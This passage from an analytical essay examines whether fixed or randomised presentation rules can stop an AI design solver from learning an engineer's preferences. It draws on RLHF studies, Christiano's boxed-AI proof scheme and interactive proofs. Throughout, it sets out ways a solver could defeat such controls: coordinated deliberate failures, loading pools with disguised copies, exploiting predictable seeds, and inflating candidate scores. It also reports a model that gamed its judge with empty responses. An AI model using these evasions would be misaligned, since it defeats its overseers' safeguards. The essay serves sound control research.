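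The offline learner differed in more than its choice of pairs, so this tenfold gain isn't a slow-down factor for menus. All the responses it showed came from the original model, so it never received judgements on the better responses it was learning to write. A closer comparison is with another learner in the same paper, which updated its model after every 64 picks and showed a random two of its 16 latest responses. Its responses stayed up to date, so it mainly gave up the choice of pair. Asghari and colleagues plot its results but state a multiple only for the offline comparison. According to The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, this plain online training helps but doesn't close the gap. The slow-down factor for random pairs therefore lies between one and the offline figure.

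Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain at a million picks by extending curves fitted to the measured results. They extended the offline curve from 200,000 picks to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. The projection is unsuitable as an estimate of how far a limit on menus would slow a solver, both because of this extrapolation and because it too uses the offline baseline.

Earlier work found smaller gains. The best learner in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, drew two plausible reward models at random for each query and showed the response each one scored highest. It needed far fewer queries than a learner that did not select its pairs. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in this earlier literature at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

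### Why another study found no gain

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable advantage in letting the learner choose which pairs of responses to compare. The researchers trained four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on comparisons between the models' own responses. Other AI models, from a small reward model to GPT-5, judged the same number of pairs whether the learner chose them or drew them at random.

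Across the 27 combinations of judge, model and task, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and chosen pairs in 10. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 55% of the time after training on random pairs and 49% after training on chosen ones. Choosing the pairs also made each training cycle take 20 times as long.

The learner in this study used a different rule from Asghari and colleagues' learner. It first picked the prompts for which its output was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. It therefore tended to ask questions whose answers it could already predict. A solver trying to learn a goal would look for questions to which its guesses about the goal predict different answers. Suppose it has two equally likely guesses about the engineer and can show one of three menus, each with a sturdy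 pump and a cheap one.

| Menu | Chance of the sturdy pump under guess 1 | Chance under guess 2 | Information from the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| B | 95% | 95% | none |
| C | 50% | 50% | none |

Asghari and colleagues' rule selects menu A, while a rule that favours large predicted differences selects menu B. The second rule can be worse than giving the solver no control over the menu. In the one-weight calculation at s = 20, a solver that showed only pairs with thresholds 0.2 away from w would need about 1,400 choices to reach the accuracy that random menus reach with 500. A pick that contradicts a confident prediction is very informative, but such picks become rarer as the solver's predictions improve.

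Theoretical work on RLHF points to the same difficulty. Under the logit model, raters almost always pick a response that is much better than its rival, so a learner may need a very large number of comparisons before one shows how large the difference is. In *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, Chen et al. (2025) developed the first method of this kind whose required number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. In their tests, it needed less data than earlier methods, with or without deliberate exploration.

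Oh and colleagues tested only one rule for choosing pairs, as they acknowledge, and it isn't the rule a goal-seeking solver would use. Their learner also had no separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues found that learners without one weren't competitive. Oh and colleagues' negative result is therefore weak evidence that a solver would gain nothing from composing its menus.

They suggest the result occurred because a capable model's own responses are already so varied and relevant that the model learns most of what it can from random pairs. If a solver's pool of pumps is equally varied, the solver will learn a good deal about the engineer from random menus, and losing control over the selection will slow it down less.

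The same study shows why win rates are a poor measure of how well a learner understands a goal. In one run, a Gemma model trained with a safety-focused reward model as its judge gave shorter and shorter responses until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. The model had learned what the judge would approve without learning to help anyone. The main results from Asghari and colleagues and from Oh and colleagues are based on win rates, so they measure how quickly a learner wins approval. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about approval, but accurately estimating the engineer's exchange rate between money and reliability might take a quite different number of picks.

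### Control over which problems reach the chooser

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tested a learner that also decides which prompts to show the rater. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and 20 small reward networks each vote for the best one. If the votes are split, the learner asks the rater. If the networks largely agree, it predicts the rater's answer and trains on that prediction. When it asks the rater, it pairs one network's top choice with the response that the networks disagree about most when comparing it with that choice.

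The baseline, online DPO, trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It samples two responses from the current model and always sends both to the rater. The table gives win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses.

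| Model | Online DPO, end of training | AERO, first checkpoint | AERO, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.8 after 64,000 picks | 10.0 after 5,700 | 11.7 after 27,300 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.9 after 64,000 picks | 13.6 after 6,800 | 15.3 after 31,500 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 40.5 after 38,400 picks | 40.6 after 6,600 | 44.4 after 18,300 |

AERO finished training with a higher score than online DPO while using at most about half as many picks. At its first checkpoint, it already matched or beat online DPO's final score with between a sixth and an eleventh as many picks. These early comparisons are rough because they come from single runs and because the smallest model had scored 10.2 with online DPO halfway through training before declining. On another test, Arena-Hard, neither method clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter model over its starting version.

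Composing the menus accounts for only part of this saving. AERO also gets extra training from its own predictions, and none of the paper's four main ablations replaces its chosen pairs with random ones. One ablation isolates the choice of prompts. Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. At equal numbers of picks, the models did worse overall in all three paired runs.

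At the waterworks, the equivalent would be a solver that decides which sites need the engineer's attention. It could settle the routine sites itself and send her only those on which its guesses about her conflict. The solver would keep this control even under a rule that fixed the menu for each site.

The solver could also take over more of these decisions as its predictions improved. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 pairs that AERO had labelled on its own during the first 100 rounds of training, and the rater agreed with 76% of the labels. These were the pairs on which the learner was most confident, so its labels for the others would have been less accurate.

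AERO also drops pairs for which its networks typically predict near-even odds, between 29% and 71%, much like menu C. A solver trying to learn a precise exchange rate would have to keep some of these pairs, because its most useful menus late in the search are close contests. Dropping them made only a small difference to AERO's results, but its rater was a reward model that never made mistakes, unlike a real engineer.

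### One person and a few questions

These language-model experiments measure how fast a learner picks up preferences that many people share. The simulated rater in Asghari and colleagues' experiment was trained on real human feedback, so its preferences are closer to an average than to any one person's. The solver at the waterworks has to learn how one engineer differs from that average. She makes twenty picks a year, so she would need a thousand years to make 20,000.

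*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests whether language models can discover a single user's hidden preferences through conversation. GPT-4o plays the user and also judges the result. The models generally succeeded, but their success varied widely with the task, and the paper leaves reducing the number of steps they need to later work. A conversation gives a learner more control than a menu of pumps does, because the learner can ask about a preference directly.

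*FaST* (2025) gives the learner no such control. Every user answers the same short questionnaire, which describes several situations and offers a few varied responses to each. *FaST* then uses each person's picks to adapt a language model to them. The paper argues that tailored questions are impractical when a system starts out knowing nothing about the user, and a fixed questionnaire also avoids generating new responses for everyone. This is a reason for caution about relying on a limit on menus, because fixed menus can still reveal a good deal about a person if the options are varied enough.

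One person's preferences also change with the problem. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) addresses this in a tutoring setting with six answer styles. A rater model is given a student's question and a description of each style, but no information about the student or the student's choices, and estimates which style would serve the request worst. Asking for the worst style captured how each user's preferences shifted between questions better than the two other ways of asking the model. A solver at the waterworks would face a similar problem, because an engineer may care more about reliability at a hospital's pumping station than at a park fountain. If the solver can predict such shifts from the site alone, it needs fewer of the engineer's picks to learn what is particular to her.

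Neither *FaST* nor the latent-preference benchmark gives a slow-down factor for a single person. *FaST* doesn't compare its fixed questions with adaptive ones, and the benchmark measures models' current abilities but doesn't test better ways to choose questions. The one-weight calculation is therefore still the closer guide for the waterworks, where uncertainty about the factor matters a great deal. If the solver needs 100 steered choices, the engineer will take five years to make them. With random menus, this would rise to 25 years if the factor is 5, as in the one-weight calculation, but only to eight years if it is 1.6, as in the mazes.

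## Fixed presentation rules

A fixed presentation rule is set before the solver starts work and determines which designs the engineer will see. The waterworks might decide to show her only the cheapest pump that meets the flow and pressure requirements, breaking ties by the dictionary order of the design descriptions. Or it might list comparisons in advance and show them to her in that order, whatever she picks. Either way, her earlier picks have no effect on later menus, so the solver can't tailor a menu to get information it still lacks.

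Such rules can leave the solver with more control than is apparent. If the solver writes the design descriptions, it can word them so that its favourite comes first, so the waterworks has to generate the descriptions itself. The ranking also has to cover every valid design, not only those in the pool. Otherwise, under a rule that shows the cheapest pump in the pool, the solver can leave out cheaper pumps so that the one it wants comes first. Two proposals try to give people some assurance that the solver hasn't left out any valid designs.

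### Asking only yes-or-no questions

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) imagines a hostile solver, far more intelligent than any human, locked in a box. People want it to prove a theorem, but it could choose, from the many valid proofs, one whose text also manipulates the reader. Christiano wanted to stop the solver from choosing a harmful answer, not to hide human goals from it. But a solver that can't choose what people see also can't use the display as an experiment to learn about those goals.

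In his scheme, the solver hands each proof to an automatic filter. The filter checks the proof, discards it and tells people only whether it was valid. It always reports after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, so the solver can't send signals by answering early or late. People then proceed as follows:

1. They ask a fresh copy of the solver for a proof one symbol long. If it fails, they ask another copy for a proof two symbols long, and so on until the filter reports a success.
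2. They ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If this fails, the proof must begin with 1.
3. They extend the known beginning by one symbol at a time until they have the whole proof.

Suppose the only valid answers are 0110, 0111 and 1010. The questions about lengths 1, 2 and 3 fail, and the question about length 4 succeeds. Of the questions about how the answer begins, 0 succeeds, 00 fails, 010 fails and 0110 succeeds. After eight questions, two for each bit, people have 0110, which comes first in dictionary order among the shortest valid answers.

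Two questions per bit is far too many for a long proof, so Christiano also sketched a faster version. A binary search finds the length of a trillion-symbol proof in about 40 questions. People then add random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs, so k constraints leave roughly one valid proof in 2ᵏ. Another binary search of about 40 questions finds how many constraints leave a single valid proof, and the filter lets that proof through in full. This version takes about 80 questions in total, but it produces a random valid proof instead of the first in dictionary order.

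A copy of the solver can fail on purpose, but it can't fake a success, because the filter checks the proof. To prevent deliberate failures, people reward a copy if the filter reports a success and destroy it otherwise. The scheme assumes that each copy cares more about earning the reward and avoiding destruction than about anything it could achieve by failing.

Commenters objected that the copies might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. In the example, the copies could fail every question that 1010 doesn't satisfy, and the search would end at 1010. Coordinated copies could lead the search to any valid answer this way, so they would have as much choice as a solver that handed over a proof.

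Christiano first replied that no copy would give up its own reward, since the others could do nothing for it afterwards. He later accepted that he couldn't prove this. For example, a copy might hold back if it suspected that it was a simulation and that its failure would earn the real copy a reward. Another commenter suggested that copies might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would have to give up its reward. Christiano eventually added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

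A waterworks could have the same problem even if the solver isn't hostile and doesn't reason in unusual ways. If developers train one solver on its total reward over many sites, failing deliberately at one site can increase its reward at the next.

### Proving that nothing comes earlier

Christiano's scheme is weak because the solver can answer "no" without proof. A later essay, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, proposes requiring the solver to prove its "no" answers too. The solver can prove a "yes" by producing a valid design, but a "no" is a claim about every design that would come earlier in the order.

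If the descriptions are short, the filter can check for itself that no earlier design exists. Only about a million strings have fewer than 20 bits, so the filter can test them all. One of Christiano's commenters put the practical limit at around 2⁷⁰ strings. For longer descriptions, the solver would have to supply a proof, and such proofs can be enormous. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) mentions examples that run to petabytes.

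An interactive proof avoids this by having the filter ask the solver random questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim. For example, if true is 1 and false is 0, the condition "x and y" becomes the product xy. Adding xy over all four combinations of x and y gives the number of solutions, which is 1. Suppose the solver claims the sum is 0.

The filter asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is x, since x × 0 + x × 1 = x, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support its claim, the solver has to send a different line, such as one that is 0 everywhere. The filter picks a random number r from a huge range, computes r × 0 + r × 1 and compares the result with the solver's line at r. Two different lines share at most one point, so the false line almost certainly fails. With more variables, the filter can't compute the sum at r itself, so it asks the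 solver about the next variable in the same way. In the simplest version, a problem with 100 variables takes about 100 rounds, while a direct check would have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this to every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. Finding the shortest answer, with ties broken by dictionary order, is one of these problems, so the filter can verify the rule's one acceptable answer with a negligible chance of error.

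The essay leaves open how much extra work these proofs would require from the solver. Couillard and colleagues built a working version for solvers that represent logical formulas as binary decision diagrams, which store all of a formula's solutions compactly. The solver's extra work grew only in proportion to its original work, the filter's running time was negligible, and the chance of error was at most one in ten billion. But *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) points out that none of the modern solvers that prove a formula has no solution use such diagrams. It gives the first interactive proof for an older procedure based on resolution, a rule for combining logical clauses.

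*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) extends this by questioning several provers. Such protocols generally work even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, but fail if the provers can communicate during the questioning. All of these methods apply to logical formulas, so someone would first have to translate a pump's flow and pressure requirements into one.

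Christiano's scheme depends on the solver's goals. The interactive version lets people trust any answer that passes the filter, whatever those goals are, but it needs a precise mathematical statement of the problem and a solver with the resources to produce the proofs. Both schemes need a filter without exploitable bugs. Christiano thought this realistic for proof checkers, which are short programs, but a filter for pumps would have to include a model of how pumps behave.

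Even with interactive proofs, a solver can decline to answer, and nobody can tell whether it was unable or unwilling. The essay calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, because well-chosen refusals can lead people to ask different questions. At the waterworks, a refusal might lead the engineer to relax either the budget or the reliability requirement, and her first choice reveals something about w, the weight she puts on reliability relative to cost. The essay suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each possible response. For example, the waterworks could commit to raising the budget by 10% after any refusal.

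### A preset list of comparisons

A list of comparisons can stop the solver's progress at a chosen accuracy, which most limits can't do. Suppose the list contains nine two-pump menus with thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. An errorless engineer with w = 0.62 picks the more reliable pump in the first six menus and the cheaper one in the last three. The solver can infer from these picks that w lies between 0.6 and 0.7, but repeating the list can't narrow that range because the engineer makes the same picks every time.

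| Required width | Steered choices | Random choices | Nine preset comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 198 | never |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,998 | never |

At a width of 0.1, the preset list slows the solver by a factor of only 2.25, half as much as random menus do, because evenly spaced thresholds waste fewer questions. At finer widths the factor is infinite, because the solver can never narrow w that far. With k evenly spaced thresholds, the final width is 1/(k + 1), so the waterworks can control how much it reveals by choosing k. If knowing w to within 0.1 is dangerous, the waterworks needs a shorter list.

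Whether the floor still holds when an engineer makes mistakes depends on the pattern of those mistakes. If she picks the wrong pump 20% of the time, no matter how closely matched the pumps are, the solver can average out her mistakes by repeating the list. It still can't get below a width of 0.1, because her picks follow the same pattern whether w is 0.61 or 0.69.

Logit errors remove the floor because they let a solver that sees enough repeats tell apart engineers with similar weights. With a slope of 20, an engineer with w = 0.61 picks the more reliable pump at the 0.6 threshold 55% of the time, and one with w = 0.69 picks it 86% of the time. One pass through the list supplies about 200 units of Fisher information, so a standard error of 0.01 takes 50 passes, or 450 choices. The same precision would take 100 choices with steering and 500 with random menus, so an endlessly repeated list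 protects slightly less than random menus do. If the waterworks uses the list only once, the standard error stays at about 0.07.

### What acceptance and rejection still reveal

When the rule allows only one answer per site, the engineer can still accept or reject it. Suppose that rejecting a new pump means keeping the old one, which is less reliable but costs nothing to buy. Her decision then shows whether w is above a threshold that the solver didn't choose but that varies from site to site. If the thresholds happen to be spread evenly over the whole range, the solver learns as fast as it would from random menus, and can find w to within 0.01 after about 198 decisions by an engineer who makes no errors. A rule with a unique answer can therefore remove all of the solver's control and still have no floor.

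More information leaks if a rejection brings up the next design in the order. If the engineer goes through eight pumps one at a time, she can accept any of them or reject them all, and these nine possible outcomes can carry up to 3.2 bits, compared with at most one bit for a single decision. The waterworks can prevent this by showing no more designs after a rejection, but she may then have to keep an old pump when the second design would have suited her.

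### Designs made to come first

Anyone who knows a fixed rule can produce candidates that do well under it. Chronological social media feeds, which show the newest posts first, have this problem. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian reporters that the most effective way to reach people in such a feed is to post more often, which companies can do more easily than ordinary users, according to Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”* (2026). He said the feed fills up with brands and publishers as a result.

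Mosseri has a commercial interest in the ranked feed, but independent data partly support him. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, compared the posts X users would see under each setting and found that news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Chronological order may not be the only cause. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, argues that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

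A solver doesn't need to submit many designs, because it can leave out any that would come before the one it prefers. It can exploit a preset list of comparisons in a different way. Few pools contain a pair of pumps with a threshold of exactly 0.6, so the waterworks has to accept pairs that come close. If it accepts anything within 0.05, the solver can put a threshold almost anywhere, though it has to wait for the right place in the list. Each pass through the list after the first then halves the remaining range at least once. Four such passes narrow the w of an engineer who makes no errors to within 0.01, after at most 45 choices in all, and the infinite factor falls to about six. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver could only establish that w lies between 0.61 and 0.69 for an engineer whose w is 0.62.

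### The cost of a fixed order

The first valid proof of a theorem may be as good as any other, because people mainly want to know that the theorem is true. But a pump that only just meets the requirements may be noisy, hard to repair or expensive to run, and a rule based on description length or dictionary order does not select for these qualities. The engineer can expect a pump no better in these respects than an acceptable one drawn at random, unless good designs happen to have short descriptions.

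Ranking by general quality would recover part of the loss. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models an item's value to a buyer as a mixture of quality that everyone appreciates and personal fit, where ρ measures the weight of personal fit. With many items and no limit on supply, an accurate public ranking of n items improves the average outcome by about

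(1 − ρ) × σ × √(2 ln n),

where σ is the spread in general quality. For 100 pumps, this is about 2.4σ if ρ is 0.2 and only 0.6σ if ρ is 0.8. A fixed order therefore costs little when engineers mostly agree and a lot when they don't. A better order also reveals more, because a solver that knows the waterworks ranks pumps by a score with w = 0.6 has learned a good estimate of w before anyone picks.

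Online shops provide the closest field evidence, since their customers also choose among products with prices and measurable attributes. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with nine million shoppers at the furniture retailer Wayfair. One group saw products ranked based on their own browsing, and the other saw a general bestseller ranking. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

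A fixed rule could do more harm at the waterworks than at Wayfair, because the engineer sees only the candidates the rule selects, while a shopper who dislikes the first page can scroll through thousands of chairs. Both groups at Wayfair also saw the bestseller order on their first visit, which reduces the measured difference.

Personalised rankings can benefit buyers even if the seller also uses them for its own ends. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large experiment at an online retailer whose algorithm gave some weight to profitable products. Buyers still did substantially better than when they all saw the same bestseller ranking. A waterworks that adopts a fixed rule may likewise lose something valuable, even if the solver had been using its menus to study the engineer.

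Experiments with chronological feeds provide less evidence about this drawback. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. The study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). People on chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content.

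On X, the effect of removing the algorithm was smaller. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. It fell by 0.06 when others switched the opposite way, which could be due to chance.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it would reduce retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but would increase engagement in about a third of the months. Constantin also reports Mosseri's own figure, a fall in engagement of up to 50%, along with a sharp drop in satisfaction. Mosseri gave no detailed data.

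Less engagement doesn't necessarily mean a worse feed. Australia is considering a law that would make platforms let users turn ranking off, and Constantin notes that its supporters regard time spent on the platforms as part of the harm. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users leaned slightly towards the algorithm. Feed items are also free, and people can skip them in a second. The engineer makes one expensive choice and lives with it for years, so the returned chairs at Wayfair are a better guide to her losses than retweets.

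The experiment on X does bear on when to introduce a fixed rule. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to accounts that people started following under the algorithm and kept following afterwards. The choice record at the waterworks would persist similarly. A solver that had used steered menus to narrow w to within 0.01 would keep that estimate after the waterworks switched to a fixed list.

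## Random draws from the pool

Under a fixed rule, the solver can predict which designs the engineer will see. A random draw prevents this. The waterworks collects the solver's acceptable designs for a site, say sixteen, draws two at random and shows them in random order. If the solver had no influence over the pool, it would need about 198 picks from an engineer who makes no errors to find w to within 0.01, compared with 7 using steered menus. But the solver usually generates the pool, which can restore most of the control it lost.

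### Sealing the random number

The draw works only if the solver can neither predict nor influence it. The waterworks can arrange this as follows:

1. Before the solver starts on a site, an official generates a long random number, keeps it secret and publishes its fingerprint, a short code computed with a cryptographic hash function. In practice, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the number or find a second number with the same fingerprint.
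2. The solver submits its pool. The waterworks numbers the designs and freezes the list, so nobody can add, remove or reword a design.
3. The official reveals the number, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint.
4. A public formula turns the number into two positions on the list and an order, such as design 11 followed by design 3.
5. The engineer picks one of the two or rejects both. The waterworks logs the number, the fingerprint, the whole pool, the menu and her response.

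In *committed randomness*, someone fixes and seals the value that determines the draw before the pool is known, then reveals it afterward. The solver can't arrange its pool to suit the value, and the official can't keep drawing until a convenient pair comes up. If the official rolled dice after the pool arrived, the solver couldn't predict the result either, but nobody could tell later whether the official had rerolled.

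The scheme fails completely if the solver learns the draw in advance. If it knows that positions 3 and 11 will be drawn, it can put the two designs it wants compared there and fill the other places with ordinary ones, and nothing in the pool would look wrong. Programmers can also easily make draws predictable by accident, because they like to be able to repeat them. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python*, a guide to software for simulating tests, uses each examinee's index number as the starting value for the random draws. This is harmless in a simulation, but a waterworks that used site numbers in the same way would let the solver compute every menu in advance.

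The first draw also has to be final. Otherwise the solver could get another draw by reporting a mistake in its pool whenever it would learn little from the menu.

*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) tests a similar arrangement on financial tasks such as fraud detection. A program outside the AI agent's control assembles the candidates and freezes the list. The agent scores them without knowing the sealed random number, and a weighted lottery then decides which ones to show, in random order. Attempts to manipulate the order never succeeded, but inflating the scores of a favoured candidate worked 83% of the time, and setting every score just above the cut-off worked 75% of the time.

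Overall, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time, whether the number was sealed or visible to the agent. The paper nevertheless concludes that exposing the number made one type of attack more effective. With a small pool and few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A likely reason for the equal rates is that the agent's scores influenced the lottery odds, so it could favour a candidate without predicting the draw. The waterworks should therefore give every design the same odds, whatever the solver says about it.

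### Loading the pool

Equal odds do little to slow the solver if it fills the pool with copies. Suppose it is testing whether w is above 0.5. It submits eight copies of a sturdy pump and eight of a cheap one, chosen so that the threshold between them is 0.5. Sixteen designs make 120 possible pairs, and 8 × 8 = 64 of these contain one pump of each kind, so a random menu tests the threshold 53% of the time. Otherwise the engineer sees two copies of the same pump, and the solver tries again at the next site. Seven useful picks take 7 × 120/64, or about 13 choices on average. The slow-down factor falls from 28 to 1.9.

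Exact copies would be easy to spot, since nearly half the menus would show the same pump twice. The solver can disguise them by changing the casing or the bolt pattern, which affects neither cost nor reliability.

The solver may not need copies at all. A pair's threshold depends only on the ratio of extra cost to extra reliability. If every additional 0.05 of reliability adds 0.05 to the cost, all 120 pairs have a threshold of 0.5. Every possible menu then tests the engineer's preferences against the same threshold, even though the pool looks varied, with pumps ranging from cheap and fragile to expensive and sturdy. If she makes no errors, the solver needs only seven choices, the same number as when it composes the menus itself.

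Errors in close contests make this trick less effective. At a given threshold, the information from a choice grows with the square of the difference between the two pumps. For sixteen evenly spaced designs, a random pair gives on average a fifth as much information as the widest pair. If the widest pair has a slope of 20, the solver needs about 500 choices to reach a standard error of 0.01, compared with 188 using two sets of copies and 100 using steered menus. An independent pool with the same widest slope would need more than 500 choices.

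Ordinary design decisions can also affect how much a random menu reveals. In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, the language model generated candidate responses by sampling from the five most likely continuations at each step, but it always used the most likely one for its final answers. The researchers wanted the candidates to vary enough for a choice between them to be informative. Their random-pair learner also benefited, because it drew from the same kind of pool.

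### Keeping the pool varied

Removing near-duplicates makes things worse if the waterworks does nothing else. Once it deletes the extra copies from the loaded pool, only two designs remain, and the menu is certain to contain both. The waterworks also has to require a minimum number of distinct designs and reject any pool with fewer.

A rule that requires designs to differ must also specify which differences count. If the casing counts, the solver can submit the same pump in sixteen casings. If only the attributes that matter to the engineer count, the rule reveals those attributes to the solver, which can be worth thousands of choices when a pump has fifty attributes. Neither version excludes the pool in which cost and reliability rise together, because its designs really are different.

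The waterworks could instead compute the threshold for each of the 120 pairs and require at least 8% of them to fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The solver could still aim up to 28% of the pairs at one threshold, and would need fewer than 20 error-free choices to find w to within 0.01. A stricter rule would limit this further but reject more honest pools, because real designs may cluster around a few trade-offs. The waterworks would also need to know which attributes to compare to calculate the thresholds.

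Another remedy is to take candidates from independent sources. If another system supplies half the pool, the solver can submit four copies of each of its two pumps, and 16 of the 120 pairs will test its threshold. The other pairs also provide some information by chance, so the solver needs about 30 choices. If the solver supplies only a quarter of the pool, it needs about 75. Diluting the pool therefore helps a good deal, but even with a small share the solver needs far fewer than 198 choices.

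These figures assume that the solver can't see the other designs before submitting its own. Otherwise it could design a pump to pair with each of them. The systems also have to be substantially different, since two copies of the same model might bias the pool in the same way without communicating.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz avoid the problem by drawing all candidates from a predefined list. A waterworks could do the same with a manufacturer's catalogue, but it would then give up the new designs it wanted from the solver.

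### The loss of quality

A random draw of two designs from the sixteen candidates has a one in eight chance of including the design the engineer would value most. Suppose the values the engineer would place on the candidates are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best of the sixteen is then 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 96% of acceptable designs. The better of two random candidates averages 0.56 standard deviations above it, which is better than about 71%.

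A shortlist recovers most of this loss. The top four of sixteen candidates average 1.77, 1.28, 0.99 and 0.76. They make six pairs. The best design is in three of them, the second-best is the better design in two, and the third-best in one. The engineer's pick therefore averages

(3 × 1.77 + 2 × 1.28 + 0.99) / 6 ≈ 1.48.

The next table shows how the result changes with the length of the shortlist. The last column gives the average number of error-free choices the solver needs to find w to within 0.01 if it fills half the shortlist with one pump and half with another.

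| Two drawn at random from | Average score of the pick, honest pool | Possible pairs | Choices needed, loaded shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best 2 | 1.77 | 1 | 7 |
| the best 4 | 1.48 | 6 | 10.5 |
| the best 8 | 1.10 | 28 | 12 |
| all 16 | 0.56 | 120 | 13 |

A shorter shortlist gives the engineer better pumps but makes the menu easier to predict, and a shortlist of two leaves nothing to draw at random. But a longer shortlist adds little protection against a solver that can load it with designs it favors. Going from four designs to sixteen lowers quality by 0.92 standard deviations and adds only two or three choices to the solver's work. The waterworks should use a long shortlist only if it has good reason to think that the pool is independent.

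These scores assume that the engineer always recognises the better of two pumps and that the shortlist ranks designs exactly as she would. A ranking that good would already contain the model of her goals that the limit is meant to withhold. If the ranking correlates at 0.5 with hers, two random designs from the top four give her a score of about 1.1, still twice as good as a draw from the whole pool. The loss from any random draw is larger if one design is far better than the rest, which might happen if the solver finds an unusual solution.

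Ranking can also make the random menus more informative. Two designs with nearly equal scores under a ranking with w = 0.6 usually have a threshold near 0.6. If the engineer's own weight is also near 0.6, the shortlist will contain many of the close comparisons that a steering solver would choose. How well random draws limit the solver's control therefore depends heavily on who computes the shortlist and whether the solver can see the ranking.

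A menu can also combine a fixed place with a random one. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) describes a similar compromise for a page with 30 advertising slots. Reserving the top eight for proven advertisements protects about 42% of the page's visibility, and the platform tests less certain ones in the slots below. The engineer could likewise always see the top-ranked pump, alongside one drawn at random from the rest. But this arrangement is the easiest for the solver to manipulate. If it submits one pump that will rank first and fifteen copies of another, every menu will show those two designs.

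### Partly random questions in adaptive tests

Computerised adaptive tests provide measurements of how much information a learner loses through randomness. Such a test estimates a person's ability from the answers so far and uses that estimate to pick the next question, usually by maximising Fisher information, as a steering solver would. If the test always picks the most informative question, it uses a few questions so often that people can memorise and share them. Test makers therefore randomise the selection, a practice called *exposure control*. Unlike the waterworks, they want to protect the questions while learning about the person as quickly as before.

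*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) describes the two best-known methods. The *randomesque* method picks at random from several of the most informative questions. The *Sympson-Hetter* method gives each question a probability of passing a filter. If the best question fails, the test tries the next best, and so on. Simulations set these probabilities in advance so that no question exceeds a target rate of use. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that the filter may still leave some questions rarely used.

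Han compared twenty combinations of selection and exposure rules, each with 2,000 simulated people answering 20 questions from a bank of 400. When the test always chose the most informative question, at least half the bank went unused. The randomesque method hardly affected precision, but it only slightly reduced how often the most popular questions appeared. The Sympson-Hetter method limited each question to at most 20% of tests. A stricter method applied the same cap separately at each ability level. It caused large errors for people with very high or low ability because the bank had too few suitable questions for them.

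More recent simulations also find a small slow-down. Lim and Han (2025), in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, drew each question in a simulated licensing exam from the two to four most informative ones. The best of their three methods reduced the share of unused questions from 35.6% to 5.0%. The tests averaged 41 to 43 questions, compared with 33.7 for the fully steered version, a slow-down factor of 1.2 to 1.3 with almost the same error. Much of the extra length came from another feature, which saved the most discriminating questions for later in the test. But no test could stop before question 32, so the fully steered version might have averaged fewer than 33.7 questions without that minimum.

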